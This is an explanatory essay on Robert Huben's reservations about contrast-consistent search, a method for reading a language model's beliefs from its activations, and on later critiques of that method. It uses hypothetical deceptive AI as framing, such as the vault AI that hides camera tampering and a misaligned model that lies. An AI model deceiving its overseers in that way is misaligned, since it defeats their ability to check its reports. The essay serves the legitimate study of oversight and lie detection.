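# Robert Huben's 2022 Reservations about Contrast-Consistent Search

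## What did contrast-consistent search claim, and what did Huben object to?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for reading answers to yes-or-no questions out of a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes as it processes a text. It needs no labelled examples and doesn't use the model's written output. Burns, Ye and colleagues presented it in December 2022, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, as an early step towards finding out what a model has learned about the world, whether or not that appears in its output. Later that month Robert Huben, who posts as Robert_AIZI on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, wrote two responses. The first was mostly praise. In the second he raised six objections, mostly about whether the method finds what its inventors were looking for.

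### The problem behind the method

A year earlier, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had described the problem this line of work is named after, usually shortened to ELK. Its example is an AI that runs the security system of a vault containing a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences look good because they tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere internally, but the footage doesn't show it. ELK is the problem of getting the AI to report such facts when people cannot check the answer.

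Christiano and colleagues explain why training a model to answer honestly on questions that people can check might not make it honest on the rest. The model could learn to translate what it has worked out into human terms, or it could learn to predict what a human would conclude from the footage and say that. Both methods give the same answers whenever the human is right, so training on those answers doesn't favor the honest one. The answers differ only in the cases that matter, where the human would be fooled.

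Huben started from the problem that a language model's output serves some aim other than reporting what the model "knows." Language models learn to predict the next word, so a model that "knows" a fact will still output a denial if that is the likelier continuation. A later system might output a statement because it raises a score. Huben thought a solution would far exceed everything AI safety had achieved so far, since one could then ask an AI whether it planned to kill people and learn something from the reply.

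He added in a footnote that you cannot simply train a model to report its beliefs. To reward accurate reports, you would have to know the beliefs already, and you would probably end up with a model that reports what people think it knows. A commenter disagreed, arguing that rewards that are usually correct might well produce an honest model anyway. Friedl, Ward and colleagues later proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem supports Huben's worry, but it rules out only a guarantee of honesty, and the commenter had claimed only a good chance.

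The theorem also does not rule out methods that look inside the model, such as CCS. Some such method is still needed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) discusses ELK as an obstacle to any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that rests on an AI's honesty, because honest-looking output proves little if it may not match what the model believes.

### How CCS works

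Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts from the logical rule that if a statement is true with probability p, its negation is true with probability 1 − p. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features inside a language model other than truth would satisfy this rule, so searching for one that does should have a good chance of finding truth. Huben called anything in the activations that satisfies the rule "truth-like", a deliberately looser term than "truth".

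Contrast-consistent search starts with a set of questions that each have two opposite answers, with no labels marking which is correct. The researchers write each question twice, once with each answer, and call the two texts a contrast pair. For a film review that reads "I loved this movie", both texts ask whether its sentiment is positive or negative, but x⁺ ends with the answer "positive" and x⁻ ends with "negative".

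The researchers then run the language model on both texts and record its activations at the last word or word fragment, usually in the final layer. These vectors are written φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). The method does not change the model at any point.

The two vectors differ for two reasons: the texts end in different words, and one text is true while the other is false. The researchers want only the second difference. The first is a real danger, because a classifier that gave probability 1 to every text ending in "positive" and 0 to every text ending in "negative" would obey the rule of negation perfectly and know nothing about films. So they normalise. They take the average activation μ⁺ of all the "positive" texts and subtract it from each of them, and do the same with the average μ⁻ of the "negative" texts:

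φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

The two groups now have the same average and no longer form separate clusters. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, but they consider that step less important.)

Next comes the probe, a small classifier that turns a normalised activation into a probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible on average over all the contrast pairs:

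consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Suppose the probe gives the "positive" text a probability of 0.9 and the "negative" text 0.2. These add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total loss is 0.05. CCS then averages its two estimates of the probability that "positive" is right, 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The average is 0.85, which is above 0.5, so CCS answers "positive".

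Without the confidence loss, the probe could reach zero loss by giving both texts a probability of 0.5 on every question, whatever the truth, because the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence loss for those probabilities is 0.25. The consistency loss is also needed, because a probe that gave both texts a probability of 0 would have a confidence loss of zero but a consistency loss of 1. Both losses are zero only when one text gets probability 1 and the other 0.

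The formula has a small flaw. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out that the confidence loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not probabilities near 1. If a probe had to give the same number k to every text, its loss would be (2k − 1)² + k², which is smallest at k = 0.4, although there is no reason to prefer 0.4 to 0.6. They use a symmetric version that removes the bias.

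Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested what the confidence loss does in practice. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one loss or the other switched off, using five datasets on which ordinary CCS does well. Depending on the dataset, average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. When they blocked the fifty-fifty solution by other means, accuracy with the consistency loss alone was still only 58% to 74%, so the confidence loss must do something besides ruling out that solution. They found that it pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in contrast pairs the difference between the two answers is often one of those directions. This is a problem for the original argument, which relied mostly on the logic of negation to identify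 the right direction.

The losses don't determine which side of the probe means "true". A probe that classifies every true text as false and every false text as true scores just as well. Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does the same when testing CCS. This uses labels, though only to choose between the two readings at the scoring stage. The original paper sketches a way to avoid this. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so the claim that both are true is false. The false side is therefore the one where the probe puts that combined claim.

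### What the paper claimed

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, which covered subjects such as the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news stories, the endings of short stories and common sense. They compared CCS with zero-shot accuracy, which is how often the model's own output is right when someone asks it directly and gives no examples. They calibrated the zero-shot outputs so that both answers came up equally often. CCS was 4 percentage points more accurate on average across five of the models. The average leaves out the sixth, T0, because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

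They also claimed that CCS is less sensitive to wording than direct questioning. Each dataset came with several differently phrased prompts, and accuracy varied roughly half as much between them with CCS. They also claimed that CCS withstands misleading prompts. They put a series of absurd questions and answers before the real question (one has the 1992 Olympics taking place on the moon), hoping the model would imitate the nonsense. CCS kept its accuracy in the one model whose direct answers became clearly worse.

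Two further results supported the larger claim that CCS finds something like truth and doesn't just repeat the model's output. A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others, including datasets with different answer words, which suggested that the models represent truth in a similar way across tasks. Burns and colleagues also tested a case where the output should be of little use. They gave Amazon reviews with no blanks to DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, and put the answer word in the middle of the text instead of at the end. CCS classified 93.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the model's output. The gap is large, but it comes from one model and one easy dataset.

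The paper acknowledged that CCS can work only if the model can judge whether a text is true and does so while reading it, and that it was unclear exactly when this happens. It also acknowledged that the method had not been tested on a model that lies. In a companion post for safety researchers, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge…” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns (2022) added that the paper did not show that one could tell what a model believes from what a human would say. He expected later versions to manage this because he thought a model would contain only a few truth-like features to choose from. He also set himself an easier task than Christiano and colleagues, who wanted a method that would work in the worst case. He was content to exploit whatever helpful regularities real networks turn out to have.

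### Huben's two posts

Huben published his first post on 22 December 2022, a week after Burns's, according to LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* index. He explains the method step by step and then describes what he liked about it. CCS needs no labels, so nobody has to know in advance what the model believes. It also uses the one great advantage people have over an AI they are questioning, the ability to look inside it. Huben thought CCS had the right form for a solution to ELK but wasn't accurate enough to be one. He would have found it just as interesting if it had not improved accuracy at all, because he cared most that it extracted knowledge in a new way.

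The second post followed on 27 December. Huben gave it two purposes, "proper calibration of hype" and suggestions about where the work might go next. Its six objections are these:

1. The headline score is too low to rely on, since 71% accuracy means a 29% error rate, and nobody should stake humanity's survival on that.
2. Zero-shot accuracy may be the wrong baseline, because a prompt that assures the model it is an advanced AI that answers correctly might raise its score without any probe.
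3. CCS may pick up some truth-like feature other than the model's own knowledge, such as the worldview of one of the many characters that a language model can play.
4. The paper measured how often CCS gave the right answer, when its stated aim was to discover what the model knows.
5. The test with misleading prompts shows little, because five of the six models resisted those prompts even when asked directly.
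6. Normalisation may not fully remove the trace of the answer word, so the probe could latch on to that word instead of truth.

The complaints about the score, the baseline and the misleading prompts concern measurement, and better models or better experiments could answer them. The third and fourth objections are more fundamental. A probe could be right 99% of the time and still be detecting what a well-informed human would say, which is the same ambiguity that Christiano and colleagues found in their vault example. Friedl and colleagues make the fourth objection precise by calling an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent itself considers most probable. Burns and colleagues scored CCS on truthfulness, while ELK requires honesty, and the two differ whenever the model is mistaken.

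Burns had already conceded part of the third objection in his companion post, so he and Huben disagreed mainly about how many truth-like features a model was likely to have. Burns expected a handful, while Huben thought there could be hundreds. Later researchers remember the post for this point. Farquhar and colleagues credit Huben with the hypothesis that role-play could give a model many such features. They cite the post under the name Huben, which connects the name to the handle Robert_AIZI.

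Despite his objections, Huben wrote that CCS was a first attempt and deserved time to develop before anyone judged it. He considered it very much an open question whether CCS could improve on its main scores or be put to productive use, and he said he would not hold it against the research if it did neither.

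## How much did the reported accuracy and robustness show?

The paper's figures largely settle Huben's objections about the score, the baseline and the misleading prompts. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the ten datasets. The zero-shot columns show the calibrated figures, and "prefix" means that the absurd questions and answers came before the real question. The supervised probe is a linear classifier that Burns and colleagues trained on the correct answers and treated as a ceiling.

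| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, prefix | CCS | CCS, prefix | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 78.0 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 | 90.7 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 65.4 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

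All six models are years out of date, so the scores matter as evidence about the method, not about what language models can do now.

### The 4-point gain

CCS beat T5's direct answers by 12.7 points, which is over 60% of the total gain across the five models. Without T5, the average gain is under 2 points. On RoBERTa, CCS did worse than the direct answers.

T5's result is easier to interpret alongside UnifiedQA's, because UnifiedQA is a T5 model with further training in answering questions. T5's direct answers were not much better than chance, and CCS helped a lot. UnifiedQA's direct answers were good, and CCS added only 1.7 points. CCS's one large gain was over a weak baseline, which could count against it, but a method for finding knowledge that the output doesn't show ought to help most when the output is poor. The result is still some evidence that T5's activations contained more than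 its answers did, though a better prompt might have brought out the same knowledge.

CCS closed 4.0 of the 16.5 points between calibrated zero-shot accuracy and the supervised probe's accuracy, or about 24%. Measured from the uncalibrated zero-shot figure of 62.8%, it closed about 40%. Paul Christiano, who had helped to pose the ELK problem, commented under Burns's companion post that CCS covered about half the gap. That is too high as an average but right for T5. Christiano was not surprised that CCS could match zero-shot accuracy, since a model would naturally represent something close to what it was about to output. He thought the margin above zero-shot was the interesting part. He was unsure how to interpret the gap between CCS and the supervised probe, because a probe may also learn from the labels what the task is.

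Huben's 29% error rate is correct, but a supervised probe would still have been wrong 16% of the time. So more than half of the error remained even with labels, and a better search for a linear direction was unlikely to remove it. Accuracy also varies widely between datasets, which the average doesn't show. When Schouten and Bloem ran CCS on Llama-2-7b in 2025, its accuracy at the answer word was 100% on a set of simple comparisons and 54% on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Someone who used CCS on questions they couldn't check would not know which kind of result they were getting, which is arguably worse than a steady 29% error rate.

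Huben wanted to give CCS time to develop, but the ordinary version hasn't become competitive since. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that CCS, using the best layer for each dataset, scored 67.0% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 63.0% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 53.0% on Alpaca (responses to instructions). The paper's own method, which also uses no human labels, scored 77.0%, 90.9% and 68.0%.

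### Would a better prompt have done as well?

Burns and colleagues took some care with their baseline. They averaged over about nine prompts per dataset. They also gave RoBERTa and DeBERTa extra training on a separate task, because these models cannot easily answer such questions without it. They then calibrated the outputs, which raised average accuracy by 4.4 points. CCS beat the calibrated baseline by only 4.0 points. Since one simple adjustment improved the baseline by more than CCS's margin over it, Huben was right to ask what other simple adjustments might do.

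Huben suggested priming the model with an assurance that it answers correctly, and he wanted to see results for both CCS and direct answers with this priming. Farquhar and colleagues later tested something close to primed CCS. They trained unsupervised probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using TruthfulQA and three prompts. The first prompt just asked whether a given answer was true or false. The second began by describing a Professor Smith who had been told to take each question literally and not to fall for common myths. The third kept the instructions but left out the professor. Both prompts with instructions gave better accuracy than the one without, especially for PCA and for k-means, a standard clustering method. The differences were less systematic in other models.

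The professor prompt came from TruthfulQA, which had found that it improved models' written answers. So priming can improve written answers, as Huben guessed, and probes too. Neither experiment compares primed answers with primed probes on the same questions, so they don't show whether CCS would have kept its lead.

Farquhar and colleagues drew a harsher conclusion. They argued that an instruction to read questions literally shouldn't matter if a probe is detecting truth, and that there is no principled way to choose the right prompt. The first claim is a little too strong. Burns and colleagues had said that CCS needs a model that actively judges whether a text is true as it reads, and an instruction could plausibly make a model do so. The second claim is harder to answer, because someone without labels can't tell which prompt gives the most accurate probe, and CCS was supposed to make labels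 unnecessary.

### The misleading prompts

Huben was right that the misleading prefix sharply cut zero-shot accuracy only in UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%. T5 lost 2.8 points, and RoBERTa and GPT-J did better with the prefix than without it. The prefix also hurt CCS on DeBERTa, where CCS accuracy fell by 3.1 points and zero-shot accuracy by 0.8.

The defence is that UnifiedQA is the only model that really tests whether a probe stays accurate when the output gets worse, because only UnifiedQA's output got worse. CCS's accuracy on that model rose slightly, to 83.8%, almost 13 points above that of the direct answers. Burns and colleagues called the experiment an initial proof of concept, which is a fair description of a single success.

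Huben could have strengthened this point by citing a footnote in which Burns and colleagues admit that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The prefix with absurd answers may therefore have confused UnifiedQA with unfamiliar text instead of leading it to imitate falsehoods. The paper does offer some evidence for imitation. On film reviews, the prefix made numbers more likely as the next word, and several of the absurd answers contained numbers. But answering a question about a review's mood with a number looks more like losing track of the task than lying.

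The result also depended on which activations the probe used. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes the answer. CCS held up on the encoder's activations, but on the decoder's its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the accuracy of the direct answers. Burns and colleagues could justify using the encoder without labels, because CCS generally reached a lower training loss there. They took the difference in robustness as a sign that activations further from the output are less affected by what the model is about to write. That seems right, but it would mean the robustness is due at least as much to the encoder as to CCS. The supervised probe also held up under the prefix, and the PCA-based method lost only 2.1 points.

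Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested a different kind of distraction by adding a few words after the answer, such as "That's right!", so that the answer no longer came last. This made no difference on UnifiedQA, but CCS became much less accurate on GPT-J's final layer, the setting that the original paper used. A supervised probe on that layer did as well as before, so the information was still there and CCS missed it. CCS did better eight layers earlier, and Roger suggested that GPT-J's last layer keeps mainly what helps to predict the next word.

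### Where the accuracy came from

Even the modest gain might not have come from CCS's search for a feature that obeys the logic of negation, which was what made the method interesting. Burns and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They took the difference between the two normalised activations in each contrast pair, used PCA to find the direction along which these differences vary most, and sorted the questions by which side of zero they fell on. This scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Burns and colleagues welcomed the result because they took it to mean that truth was a prominent feature and easy to find. Scott Emmons argued in May 2023 that it also showed that, once you have contrast pairs, standard methods get nearly all of the accuracy and the special loss function adds little.

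Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent classifiers of the same accuracy would. (Two independent classifiers that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%.) The excess agreement further supports Emmons's view, but it doesn't prove that both methods read the same feature, since two quite different classifiers may get the same hard questions wrong.

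Emmons also explained why the two methods behave alike, using an identity that Nora Belrose had shown him. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the positions of the two texts along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻]

where Var is the variance and E the average over all pairs. PCA picks the direction that makes this total largest. The first two terms are large when texts lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two halves of a pair lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore looks for something like what CCS looks for, without anyone having written the logic of negation into it. Farquhar and colleagues overstate the contrast when they describe PCA as ignoring consistency entirely.

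The two methods can still differ widely in accuracy. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on the full stop after the answer as well as on the answer word. On the full stop, PCA fell to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS typically scored between 92% and 98%. In all three, the accurate direction was the second or fourth principal component, not the first. So Emmons's point holds for the original experiments, which used the answer word, but not for contrast pairs in general.

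Roger tested probes with random values and no training on datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. On some easy datasets, these random probes averaged 75%. That average is partly inflated because the scoring keeps the better of each probe's two readings, but this would raise pure guessing on 400 test questions only to about 52%. The rest must come from the activations, where right and wrong answers differ so much on easy datasets that a random direction often picks up some of the difference.

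Burns replied under Roger's post that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors fivefold, and he doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. He is right that training helped a great deal, and he accepted that 50% is the wrong baseline. The original paper gives no random-probe figure, so readers can't tell from it how close a random direction would have come to the 71.2%.

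A reviewer of Burns's companion post also objected in January 2024 that choosing between the two readings on the test set gave CCS a small unfair advantage, because CCS could then never score below chance, while the methods it was compared with could. The reviewer still expected the results to hold up broadly under a fairer comparison. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements in models' output, includes CCS among its methods and chooses the reading with labels from the training data, which avoids using the test set for the choice but still requires labels.

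Labels also entered the original experiments when Burns and colleagues balanced every dataset so that each of the two answers was right equally often. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, pointed out that normalisation depends on this balance. Suppose a model marks every true text with +1 and every false text with −1 along some direction. In a balanced dataset, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts each average 0, so subtracting the averages changes nothing. If "Yes" is always right, the "Yes" texts average +1 and the "No" texts −1, and subtracting those averages leaves only zeros, which no longer distinguish true texts from false ones. If "Yes" is right three times out of four, then on the questions where it is right, the gap between the two texts in a pair shrinks from 2 to 1, so a little noise is enough to cause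 mistakes.

In their tests on film reviews, CCS became less accurate as the imbalance grew. The decline was milder on RTE, and some datasets were surprisingly resistant. Calibrated zero-shot answers also benefit from balanced data, so the original comparison wasn't unfair to the baseline in this respect. But imbalance is a problem when someone wants to use the method. Angsten and Hays give the example of asking whether each of an AI's plans would be catastrophic for humanity, where one hopes that nearly every correct answer is "no". Huben had worried that CCS might do worse on safety questions than on ordinary factual ones, and this kind of imbalance is a concrete reason why it might.

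Schouten and Bloem have since shown that CCS's accuracy doesn't depend on its particular loss function or on training by trial and error. They reason that if a direction captures the difference between the two halves of a pair, adding the halves should cancel it out, so they look for a direction along which the sums vary little compared with the activations themselves. This is an eigenproblem, a standard calculation in linear algebra that gives an exact answer with no random starting point. The new method matched CCS almost exactly where CCS was stable (both scored 94% on Amazon reviews, for example) and landed between CCS's best and worst runs where it was unstable. On SNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, CCS had ranged from 49% to 90% depending only on its random start.

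The calculation also ranks the other directions, which helps explain some of the failures. On COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, CCS usually did little better than chance. Schouten and Bloem looked at the texts that scored highest and lowest along the top direction and found that it separated unpleasant outcomes from pleasant ones. The second direction gave the right answer 70% of the time.

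## Does the method find the model's knowledge or some other consistent feature?

Burns explained in his companion post why he expected few features other than truth to obey the rule of negation, though he never claimed there would be none. On a random question, it helps a superhuman language model to work out whether an answer is true and whether a human would call it true, but rarely to work out what Bill Gates in particular would say. Researchers could list these features by running something like CCS repeatedly, each time looking for a low-loss feature that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

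Burns expected the model's own belief to be on that list. To identify it, he proposed using questions so hard that no human has an opinion on them. A feature that tracks human opinion should come out near fifty-fifty on these, while the model's belief should be confident. The original form of CCS makes this test harder to run because it trains the probe to give confident answers, however unsure the model is. As Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, a probe that gives the two halves of a pair 0.6 and 0.4 can lower its loss by giving 0.99 and 0.01 instead.

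### How many truth-like features are there?

Huben wrote that Burns expected three truth-like features: the views of a human, an aligned superhuman AI and a misaligned one. Huben thought there could be hundreds, because GPT models are good at role-play and can capture much of the diversity of human viewpoints. His examples included the views of an anarcho-syndicalist superhuman AI and a Caesaropapist one, which would want the state to run the church. These views would disagree in overlapping ways, and the majority might be wrong.

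Burns had meant those three only as examples. He usually imagined one to three bits of uncertainty at this stage, or two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't be very different. Huben's hundreds fall within that range, so the count alone doesn't settle the disagreement. Huben's choice of characters is a stronger objection than their number. All of them are superhuman, so they would all be confident on questions that humans can't answer, and Burns's test would not remove any of them. Burns also suggested looking for internal signs that a misaligned AI knows it is lying, but a sincere Caesaropapist wouldn't show those signs because it isn't lying.

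Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge might have a "stronger signal" than other consistent features, and wanted an experiment to test this. Christiano didn't think other truth-like features would be a big problem if truth had a very simple representation, because stricter consistency checks could easily rule out most of them. Another commenter suggested checking whether a feature that marks "P" and "if P then Q" as true also marks Q as true, reasoning that a model's fictional worlds would be less coherent. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such checks would be enough, because a well-simulated character's beliefs would be consistent too.

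A commenter under Burns's post argued that even an estimate of a few thousand truth-like features was optimistic. Suppose the activations have d dimensions and the model stores each of d facts on its own axis, with the fact's negation at the opposite point. Then along any direction whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, every fact sits at +1 or −1 and its negation at the opposite value, which is all that the rule of negation requires. There are 2ᵈ such directions, so three facts already give eight, one for each way of calling the three facts true or false.

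The commenter thought this exact encoding unlikely, but expected real models to store facts in groups, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans don't, which a probe could combine in many ways. Someone else replied that because a model has a limited number of parameters, its number of features can't grow faster than roughly d² log d. By "feature", the second person meant something the model actually computes, which is closer to what Burns had in mind, while the commenter meant any direction with a low CCS loss, all of which CCS could return. Under either definition, limited capacity is unlikely to keep the number small. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the number of features that neurons can store in linearly readable form can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as long as few features are active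 at once. The proof doesn't establish whether models use that capacity to store the opinions of characters.

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger looked for multiple features in real models by running CCS 20 times, each time forcing the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, with one probe for all datasets, it went from 92% to 91% after he removed the first direction. Combinations of these directions often worked as well, so he estimated that picking out the right one would take at least 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million candidates. This was far more than Burns had allowed for.

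Burns replied that the directions might differ and still give the same answers. If the true texts form one cluster and the false texts another, many planes will separate them. One of Roger's results supports this. When he removed the single direction from the average false text to the average true text, the accuracy of CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. However, Roger had used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. On easy questions like these, the model, a well-informed human and most of Huben's characters would agree, so their views would look like one feature even if they differed on everything controversial.

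Roger also found that CCS doesn't always find a truth-like feature in Huben's sense. On new questions, the probes often labeled both halves of a pair true, or both false. Their loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. They still classified most questions correctly, because they usually gave the true half a higher probability than the false one.

### Can the answer word survive normalisation?

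Huben's worry about normalisation gives an example of a consistent feature unrelated to truth. Suppose that along some direction the activations are +1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No", but each text independently has probability p of getting the wrong sign. The "Yes" texts then average 1 − 2p. Subtracting that average leaves 2p for an ordinary "Yes" text and −2(1 − p) for a flipped one. The corresponding values for "No" texts are −2p and 2(1 − p). If p is 5%, an ordinary "Yes" text moves from 1 to 0.1 and a flipped one from −1 to −1.9. Both groups now average zero, as normalisation intends, but the sign still identifies the answer word 95% of the time.

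Now take a probe that outputs 1 for every positive number and 0 for every negative one. Its loss is zero if neither text in a pair has flipped, or if both have. If only the "Yes" text has flipped, both outputs are 0 and the loss is 1. If only the "No" text has flipped, both outputs are 1 and the loss is 2. Each of these two cases has probability p(1 − p), so

expected loss = 3p(1 − p)

This is better than the loss of 0.2 from a constant answer of 0.4 only when p is below about 7%, so the answer word must leave a fairly clean trace. The trace can't be perfect, because at p = 0 normalisation removes it completely. When p is very small, the ordinary texts also end up so close to zero that the probe needs very large weights to tell them apart.

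Huben added that a small neural network could do better by taking a majority vote over several such features. If three independent features are each wrong 5% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 0.7% of the time, and the expected loss falls from 0.14 to 0.02.

A probe like this answers "Yes" to nearly everything, so it would score about 50% on balanced data. The paper's 71% average shows that CCS was usually finding something else. Huben asked Burns about the problem by email, and Burns replied that in practice the method seemed to work and not to find odd features of this kind. Huben wrote that this satisfied him and that the problem might not be a huge issue in practice.

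He may have conceded the point too early. Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using plain sentences about science and companies. They paired each with its negation, as in "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and normalised the activations as Burns and colleagues had done. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the method can't score below 50%. But the loss in the runs they tabulated was between 0.003 and 0.013, which looks excellent. On the final layer, the probe had learned to detect the word "not". It gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.968 and negated sentences 0.035, although only about half of each kind were true. On a slightly earlier layer, the averages were 0.389 and 0.601 and accuracy was 50.2%, so that probe had found some other feature unrelated to truth.

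These figures come from probes with a hidden layer of 100 neurons, the kind Huben thought more vulnerable, whereas the original paper used linear probes. The sentences also differ from the original contrast pairs, which usually ended with the answer word. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better normalisation would probably fix this particular failure. It is more worrying that the loss did not reveal the failure, because someone working without labels would have had only the loss to judge the probe by.

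### What the loss function allows

Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that no repair of this kind could be enough, because consistency rules cannot single out truth. For any property a sentence might have, such as being commonly believed, the probability that the sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, equals one. That is correct, but CCS instead compares a sentence with its negation. If the sentence is true but few people believe it, neither it nor its negation is "true and commonly believed", so a probe for that property would give both 0 and have a high consistency loss. Their example of "most people believe this" works better, because it satisfies CCS's consistency rule whenever most people take one side, and it's also the feature that ELK researchers most want to avoid.

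Farquhar and colleagues made the argument general. Let h be any way of assigning 0 or 1 to the questions, for example by tossing a coin for each. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The second line holds because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe's averaged answer is [h + (1 − (1 − h))]/2 = h. So for every possible set of answers, right or wrong, some probe gives those answers and has a perfect loss.

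Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a further theorem covers imperfect ones. Any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss, provided the confidence loss is symmetric. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, both of its probabilities are replaced by one minus themselves. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, so the consistency loss is still 0.01. The symmetric confidence loss, which counts the distance to the nearer of 0 and 1, also stays the same.

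The proofs show only that such probes exist as mathematical functions, not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can exist without CCS learning it. The proofs also don't directly contradict Burns, whose claim was about the few features that a language model actually represents. But the theorems do rule out the loss itself as the explanation for why CCS would find knowledge. Any explanation has to depend on which features are easy to find in the activations, and that has to be tested by experiment.

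### Random words and a character's opinions

The experiments used Chinchilla, T5 and an instruction-tuned version of T5 called T5-FLAN-XXL. In each experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with a modified one and trained each type of probe from 50 random seeds. They reported results for every seed, whereas Burns and colleagues had reported the one with the lowest CCS loss.

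In one experiment on film reviews, both texts in each contrast pair ended with the same meaningless word, "Banana" for a random half of the pairs and "Shed" for the rest. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the extra words. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by "Banana" and "Shed" instead. Many of the CCS probes did this with 100% accuracy, but others that differed only in their random starting point did not.

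This result puzzled a reader of the discussion post that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues published alongside the paper, because a probe that detected only "Banana" would give both halves of a pair the same probability and so have a very high loss. According to the comments, the probe instead detects a combination of words, giving a high probability to "positive" followed by "Banana" and to "negative" followed by "Shed", and a low one to the other two combinations. This satisfies the rule of negation perfectly. Normalisation doesn't remove it because it only removes the average effect of "positive" and "negative". A linear probe cannot compute such a combination from the two words separately, so the model must already represent it along its own direction. That is an odd thing for a model to represent, and a good reason not to trust intuition about how few consistent features there are.

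The result depended on which feature was more prominent. On DBpedia, a dataset about the topics of short texts, the right answer accounted for more of the variation in Chinchilla's activations than the extra word did, and PCA and k-means still found the right answer. CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the extra word. The extra words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, though some of its CCS probes learned them too.

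People are unlikely to add "Banana" to real data by accident, so another experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies. Farquhar and colleagues chose at random whether Alice thought each review was positive or negative, stated her opinion after the review, and then asked for a judgement. CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The pattern was similar across the three models and three datasets, except that T5-FLAN-XXL needed five statements of Alice's view before the effect was clear.

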